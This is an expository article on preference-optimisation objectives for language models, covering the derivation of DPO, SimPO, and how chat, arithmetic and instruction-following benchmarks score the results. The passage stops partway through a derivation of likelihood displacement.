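# Preference optimisation objectives for instruction following and reasoning in language models

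## From imitation to preference training, and how DPO works

Preference optimisation trains language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Many later objectives change part of its formula. Developers first used such methods to make chatbots more agreeable. They now also use them to train models to follow exact instructions and solve mathematical problems, where it is less obvious that preference training should help.

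### The stages of post-training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict vast amounts of ordinary text. The resulting base model can reproduce many facts, but it continues a text instead of answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties.

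Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the format of an answer and the basis of instruction following. Preference training deals mostly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify, and brings a smaller gain in capabilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves the model on tasks where a program can check the result.

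Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, ran the three stages in that order and published the data, code and intermediate models, which made the recipe a common template. They used 939,344 prompts for SFT and 354,192 preference pairs. The imbalance can be larger in models built for reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a later model from the same institute as Tülu 3.

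SFT is imitation. An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sequence of tokens, and its probability under the model $\pi_\theta$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

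A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Lowering the loss means making the given answers more likely, token by token.

This formula has no term for answers that the model should avoid. Other answers lose probability only because the total must stay at one, and the loss contains no information about which of them should lose it. A wrong digit and a harmless synonym are both just tokens that the demonstration did not contain. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but a model that faithfully imitated human text would assert it in half of its answers. Filtering the demonstrations to keep only good ones still does not teach the model about the errors that it makes itself.

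In their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues discarded the rejected answers from the preference pairs and ran SFT on the preferred ones. The resulting model was not significantly better than the SFT model they had started from. One would expect this if the preferred summaries were little better on average than what the model could already write, so that most of the usable information lay in the contrast between preferred and rejected summaries.

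### Deriving the DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collected preference pairs, trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would choose, and then adjusted the language model so that the answers it generated earned a higher reward. The last step typically used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs samples from the model throughout training and another network to estimate expected reward. RLHF worked, but it took a lot of compute and was often unstable. DPO starts from the same objective and derives a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

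The goal is to find a model $\pi$ that earns high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is useful because a learned reward is reliable only for answers like those people have judged, and without the penalty, training will lead the model to strange answers that score well. It also keeps some variety in what the model writes.

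This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ lets the reward join the reference model inside a single logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second logarithm contains the answer's probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. These products do not sum to one, so one divides them by their sum over all answers, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The expression is then a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore

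$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards 1 and 0. Under the optimal policy, the better answer has a probability of 73% at β = 1, 52% at β = 10, and almost 100% at β = 0.1.

With real answers nobody can compute $Z(x)$. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens each. But the equation can be turned round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

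$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward can therefore be written as β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the optimal model and under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio term, including the factor β, is the implicit reward. The prompt term contains the unknown $Z(x)$, which cancels because the preference model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

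To connect rewards with choices, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means that 73% choose the better answer. Only the difference counts, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, so that the implicit reward of an answer becomes

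$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

It then fits the model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity inside σ is the reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, except that the rewards come from a separate network rather than from the log-ratios. This explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

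The derivation inherits the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the model assumes consistent rankings, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because they judge each pair on a different quality. Annotators also disagree with one another, and a single reward cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes.

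The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front lies between 0 and 1. It starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders well have little further effect, while pairs in the wrong order have the most. Without the weight, training would keep pushing down the rejected answer, because log-probability has no lower limit. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted method, known as unlikelihood training, the summarisation model collapsed and filled its summaries with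 the word "when".

### One pair worked through

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the original paper, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. After some training, the model being trained gives them −38 and −37.

| | Reference model | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
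| Rejected answer | −35 | −37 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is 0.599, the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero, so the loss was log 2, or 0.693. The weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.401.

With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same movement would have produced a margin of 2, a loss of 0.127 and a weight of 0.119. A larger β thus keeps the model nearer the reference because it reaches the flat part of the curve after a smaller movement. This effect is indirect, since DPO has no separate KL term that pulls the model back during training. Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint applies only at the optimum, which they think makes DPO more prone to overfitting than PPO. If a pair occurs in the data with one fixed label, its loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so in practice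 the learning rate and the length of training also affect how far the model moves.

The loss has dropped by a quarter, but the rejected answer is still about 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, down from 148 times at the start. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimum of the KL-penalised goal ranks the preferred answer first only if the true reward difference, divided by β, exceeds the reference model's bias towards the rejected answer. In the example that bias is 5, so the reward difference would have to exceed 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means more than 62% of people choose the preferred answer.

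Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only when this condition holds for every pair. That seems too strong, because the substitution in the derivation is an identity and holds whichever answer is more likely under the optimum. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, DPO would therefore reach the RLHF solution, even if that solution ranked the answers wrongly. Their practical warning still holds: DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so a falling loss does not prove that the better answer is now the more likely one. They add that the shrinking weight can stall training before the better answer overtakes the worse one. How serious this is depends on the starting gap. In the example, the weight would still be 0.378 when the two answers became equally likely, but with a starting gap of 50 instead of 5 it would be 0.007.

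The loss also depends only on the margin, not on how the two log-probabilities changed to produce it. Log-probabilities of −42 and −41 would give the same 0.4, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely than before training. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. One response is to use anchored objectives, which constrain the direction in which each answer's probability moves.

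### Helpfulness, instruction following and reasoning

The evidence in the original paper was encouraging but narrow. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's, and human raters chose DPO over PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. None of these tasks had a correct answer or a constraint that a program could check.

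The distinction matters because "better" can refer to at least three abilities. The field usually measures helpfulness by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge comparing two answers prefers the tested model's. Instruction following, in the strict sense of Lambert and colleagues, means meeting requirements that a program can verify, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs. Reasoning means reaching a correct result, usually through several intermediate steps.

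An example from the appendix of the DPO paper shows how far a preference judgement can stray from correctness. A user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the dataset's answer, the assistant asks what the user wants to write about. The DPO model writes a long paragraph that describes African Americans as having been "the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States". GPT-4 judged the DPO answer more helpful because it was more detailed. Rafailov and colleagues also found that GPT-4, when asked simply which summary was better, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they changed the judging prompt to ask for concision as well.

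Preference training passes such tastes on to the model. Each pair records only which of two whole answers was preferred, and the loss adds up the log-probabilities of all their tokens. If preferred answers tend to be warmer, longer or better laid out, the margin can widen through those features alone. The correctness of a mathematical answer may depend on one token in several hundred, and the sum gives that token no special weight. A judge may also fail to notice that an otherwise excellent answer has four paragraphs instead of the three requested. But if the preferred answer in each pair is the one with the correct result, the same loss can teach something about reasoning. What DPO improves therefore depends heavily on how the two answers in each pair differ.

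Lambert and colleagues tested their models after every stage, so we can see how the abilities diverge. They report results on AlpacaEval 2, which gives a length-corrected win rate, IFEval, which checks constraints, and MATH, which consists of competition problems. The DPO stage used a version of the loss that normalises for answer length.

| Model size (parameters) | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
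|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| | IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

DPO raised the win rate assigned by the judge by about 20 points at every model size. Gains on IFEval ranged from 0.5 to 8.3 points. MATH scores rose by 10.5 points in the smallest model and 8.6 in the middle one, but fell by 3.5 in the largest. The preference data differed between sizes, so scale alone may not explain the fall. Still, a large gain in helpfulness did not guarantee a gain in mathematics.

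The same separation appears between finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.4 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 56.3 on AIME 2025.

RLVR rewards correctness directly. The model writes its own answers to a problem, a program checks each result against the known one or checks each constraint, and only answers that pass earn a reward. A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less resource-intensive alternative to PPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need PPO's extra value network. In the form that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*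 (2026) sets out, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure. Like DPO, GRPO learns from the contrast between answers, but the contrast comes from checking results, and the answers are recent ones from the model itself. GRPO therefore needs tasks with checkable results, whereas DPO can use any pair that someone or something can rank.

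### DPO since 2023

DPO took several months to catch on. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book that when the paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models called "aligned" had received only SFT. Researchers did not find data and settings with which DPO worked well until about the autumn. The open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular, and many variants followed in 2024.

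DPO had been the last step in many open recipes, but by 2025 it often came between SFT and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 had already used this order, Liquid AI's LFM2 used it in November 2025, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, still follows it. Ettinger and colleagues found gains at each of the three stages of Olmo 3 Think, and they credit their preference data with improving the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone achieved and with preparing it for reinforcement learning.

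Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, is more reserved about DPO in general. He thinks it can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods that can produce better models. He also thinks that which DPO variant is used matters far less than the base model and the data.

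## SimPO and what the benchmarks measure

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) became one of the best-known DPO variants of 2024. In its first tests, SimPO-trained models won more chat comparisons than DPO-trained models but did worse at grade-school arithmetic than they had before preference training. By late 2026, other researchers had repeated both comparisons and got different results. Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests score, which judge they use, and how easily a model can gain points without getting better at the task.

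### The loss

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) starts from a mismatch in DPO. The loss compares the model with a reference model, but the trained model generates its answers without one. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the preferred answer still had the lower average log-probability per token.

SimPO takes that average, multiplied by β, as its reward, and adds a target margin γ:

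$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the preferred and the rejected answer, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Each further token lowers the log-probability of the whole answer, and dividing by $|y_i|$ keeps this from putting longer answers at a disadvantage. Without the division, when the preferred answer is longer, the loss becomes small only if the model makes long text much more likely. When Meng and colleagues removed the division from SimPO on a Mistral 7B model, the model's answers grew by about a quarter and became repetitive, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

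Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. It also means that nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep it close, and they acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers got worse.

In DPO, the trained model has to exceed a different threshold for each pair of answers, set by the reference model's own preference between them. SimPO has no reference model, so it uses one constant margin, γ, for every pair. Setting γ to zero lowered the Mistral base model's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 4.7 points. Raising γ increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ordered correctly, but the win rate first rose and then fell.

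In the earlier worked example, the preferred answer had a log-probability of −38 after training and the rejected one −37. If they have 40 and 20 tokens respectively, their averages per token are −0.95 and −1.85, so SimPO puts the preferred answer well ahead even though it is still less likely as a whole. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the quantity inside σ is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, the loss is 0.371 and the weight on the gradient is 0.31. With γ = 0 the weight would be only 0.14, so the margin makes training continue for longer on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The typical β is 2 to 2.5, far above the 0.01 to 0.1 that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, because an average per token is much smaller in magnitude than a sum over an answer.

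The argument from generation is rather loose, since a model that samples one token at a time never computes an average over the finished answer. The experiments are better evidence. In one, Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO and kept the reference model. DPO's score rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on the Mistral base model, almost level with SimPO, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on the instruction-tuned Mistral model. They attributed the difference to the preference data, which had a strong length bias in the first case, while in the second the preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. Nearly all of SimPO's advantage on the base model therefore came from length normalisation, which Tülu 3's version of DPO also used.

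### Chat tests with a model as judge

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

A model can raise its AlpacaEval win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible" and compared these answers with its standard ones. Its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they prompted the same model to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

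Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judgements:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The first term is the general advantage of the tested model $m$ over the rival $b$. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh limits the effect of very large differences. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, $d_x$. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term and average the predictions over all instructions.

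With this correction, the rival model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same two prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A developer could exploit the correction by cutting answers short wherever the model was weak, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by penalising large length coefficients.

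The concise prompt still lowers the score by eight points, but this drop need not all be bias, because a shorter answer may leave out something useful. A more serious limit is that the regression corrects only for length. Dubois and colleagues mention that lists and the order of the two answers also sway model judges. AlpacaEval randomises the order but does not control for lists.

Arena-Hard handles some of these problems differently. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, grouped them by topic, had a model rate how demanding they were, and kept 500, many of them technical. The judge writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one by an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Li and colleagues also propose corrections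 for style and for a judge's preference for its own output, but the win rate that Meng and colleagues used had no length penalty. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, an objective called CPO had a win rate of 22.6%, compared with 21.0% for SimPO, and its answers were about 50% longer.

Meng and colleagues trained two base models that had already been through SFT and two released instruction-tuned models. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, raw win rates on Arena-Hard, and accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems.

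| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| | GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| | GSM8K | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
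| | GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| | GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

A developer choosing by chat benchmark scores would have picked SimPO for all four models, though its 1.2-point lead in the last Arena-Hard comparison is within the margin of error. If GSM8K scores had been the criterion, the same developer would not have applied preference optimisation to any of them.

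SimPO's chat gains appeared with human judges as well as model judges. Meng and colleagues entered a SimPO version of Google's Gemma 2 9B in Chatbot Arena, where user votes ranked it 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. This is evidence that SimPO improves chat, but not that it beats DPO, since the comparison was only with the original Gemma model.

### Tests that a program can score

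GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school test problems, and MATH has 5,000 from competitions. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model works through the problem and a program checks whether its final answer exactly matches the known one. AIME, an American competition for strong school students, is scored the same way. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

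A program scores GSM8K answers, so no judge's taste is involved, but answer format still affects the result. Whether the program finds the final answer depends on the prompt and on how the model ends its reply. Without further training, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 68.7 when Meng and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, and 78.5 in another test suite that used none. Preference training can also change format. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that DPO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score by 15.9 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model had learnt hardly any new facts, but the share of its MMLU replies that ran into the length limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%. DPO also made the model follow the requested format less closely, since the test's instructions asked for only the letter of the answer and the model wrote more before giving it. Counting unfinished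 and unreadable replies separately shows how much of a change in score comes from format. The model's developers did this for unfinished replies.

A model may also have seen the problems in training. Li and colleagues call such leakage a fundamental weakness of fixed tests. AIME partly avoids it because new problems appear every year, but with 30 problems each one is worth 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer can reverse a ranking. *DiPO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for reasoning, therefore reports AIME results by majority vote. The model answers each problem eight times, and only its most frequent answer counts. This reduces the effect of luck but also changes what the test measures. If three of the eight answers are correct and the five wrong ones all differ, the model gets full marks for a problem it usually gets wrong.

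Meng and colleagues suggested that the drops in their GSM8K scores might have come from the training data, the training settings, or a test prompt that did not match the chat format the models had learnt. They also suspected likelihood displacement, which can hinder learning from mathematical pairs whose answers differ by a single token. Scores fell less with objectives that include an SFT term on the preferred answer. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

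Users then complained about the released Llama models' performance in mathematics and general knowledge, and Meng and colleagues varied the learning rate. These figures come from running the test suite without worked examples.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
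| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 |

The middle setting raised the chat score by 18.6 points and lowered the arithmetic score by 1.5. Doubling the learning rate raised the chat score by another 9.1 points but lowered the arithmetic score by almost 20. Much of the arithmetic loss therefore came from choosing settings that suited the chat tests, rather than from the objective itself. Gemma 2 9B showed no such trade-off, as SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 72.4% while its GSM8K score stayed at about 88.

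An average over several tests can hide these losses. On the Llama 3 base model, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score by 14.8 points and raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 14.1. The mean over six tests rose by a point.

IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit constraints. Its roughly 500 prompts contain 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and a short program checks each one. A longer or more appealing reply scores no higher unless a constraint concerns those qualities. Because the program checks only the constraints, a nonsensical reply can pass if it has the requested number of paragraphs. The strict check can also fail a good reply because of an introductory line or formatting, so IFEval has a looser score that removes these before checking again. Neither score measures whether a model trained on these 25 kinds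 of constraint can follow others, so IFBench tests new ones.

Meng and colleagues called AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard "instruction-following benchmarks", although neither uses a program to check whether a model did what the user asked. So a claim that one objective trains models to follow instructions better than another may refer to tests with or without such a check.

### The comparison repeated in 2026

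In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and SimPO with their own method, RMiPO, which adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair. Their AlpacaEval 2 figures for DPO and SimPO are identical to those of 2024 in all four settings, so they are not a second test, but the other scores are new.

| Starting model | Objective | AlpacaEval 2 (as in 2024) | IFEval | MATH |
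|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO | 26.8 | 51.8 | 3.1 |
| | SimPO | 32.1 | 46.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 67.6 | 8.5 |
| | SimPO | 44.7 | 65.0 | 8.6 |

SimPO scored higher on chat, while DPO scored higher on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of about two points. The gap on Llama could therefore be due to chance, but DPO scored higher on both models. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories, SimPO was about four points ahead on both.

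The MATH scores are too low to rank the methods. Even on all 5,000 problems, the sampling error at a score of 8.5 would be about 0.4 points, and the two objectives differ by less than 0.2 points on Llama. Liao and colleagues nevertheless rank the methods on each of six tests, average the ranks, and cite MATH as evidence for RMiPO, which scores 8.96 on Llama, 0.02 points above the next method.

On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length can change which method scores higher. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, found that DPO had a higher raw win rate than SimPO with both Llama 3 8B Instruct (39.5% to 37.7%) and Gemma 2 9B (70.4% to 66.1%). SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate with both Llama (44.0% to 41.8%) and Gemma (73.1% to 66.9%). DPO's answers were about 8% longer on both models. The length-controlled rates are the better guide to quality,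 although users read the answers without any correction for length.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) report the fullest re-test in *LSC-DPO*. They trained Llama 3 8B on the same SFT and preference data as Meng and colleagues and followed their general training settings. They also re-ran Meng and colleagues' released models on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge because OpenAI had retired the original judge.

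| Llama 3 8B, base | Tested by | After SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Meng and colleagues | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| | Qu and colleagues | 6.8 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| GSM8K | Meng and colleagues | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| | Qu and colleagues | 49.2 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Arena-Hard | Meng and colleagues | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| | Qu and colleagues, new judge | 26.4 | 16.3 | 20.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's lead shrank to half a point, well within the standard error of about one point. On Qwen3 8B, a newer model, DPO was ahead by 0.4 points. DPO's settings made a larger difference than either gap. On Llama, it scored 19.2% with β = 0.01 but only 8.7% with β = 0.1.

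On GSM8K, where earlier tests had found losses, both objectives now improved arithmetic on Qwen3 as well as on Llama. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) had also found that DPO and its variants helped with mathematical problems, though little with complex reasoning. Qu and colleagues add that the models released in 2024 gave "highly similar results" under their own test procedure. If so, the earlier loss on the Llama base model came at least partly from how the test was run, perhaps from the mismatched prompts that Meng and colleagues had suspected. A real loss is more likely for Llama 3 8B Instruct, since it appeared both with and without worked examples in the prompt and depended on the learning rate.

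Arena-Hard scores changed most. Under the new judge, SimPO still beats DPO, but both do worse than the SFT model they were meant to improve. On a newer version of the test, SFT scored 9.2%, DPO 2.3% and SimPO 1.8%. Part of the reason may be that preference training taught the models to write answers that GPT-4 models of the time rated highly. According to Liao and colleagues, GPT-4 had rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the preference data for these models, and another GPT-4 model judged the results in 2024. But the SFT model's score rose so much, from 3.3% to 26.4%, that something else in the procedure may have changed too. MixEval-Hard depends less on such a judge because it scores responses against known answers.

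SimPO scored well below DPO on Arena-Hard in a different setup. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) reports results for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. SimPO scored 7.6% against DPO's 11.1% on Llama 3.2, and 25.8% against 39.0% on Qwen3. On Gemma 3 it scored 0.7%, compared with 11.8% for DPO and 7.6% for the SFT model. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's low scores to its lowering the likelihood of preferred answers. However, they used one fixed setting per objective, with SimPO's γ at 0.2, below the 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. Model size may also affect SimPO's rank. These results are better evidence that SimPO needs tuning than that it is a worse objective than DPO.

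## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

Likelihood displacement, which Afanasyev and Iov blamed for SimPO's low scores, affects DPO as well. Because the loss depends only on the reward margin, adding the same amount $c$ to both implicit rewards changes nothing:

$$(\hat r_w + c) - (\hat r_l + c) = \hat r_w - \hat r_l$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the implicit rewards of both answers leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, this shift multiplies the probability of both answers by $e^{c/\beta}$. With β = 0.1 and $c$ = −0.4, each answer becomes about 55 times less likely. If the rejected answer's probability falls by a slightly larger factor than the preferred answer's, the loss goes down.

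### Why both answers fall, and what rises instead

The algebra shows that both answers can fall, but not why training would take that route. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) works out the effect of one small training step on a single pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each answer. Up to a common factor, the step changes the log-probabilities by

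$$\Delta_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

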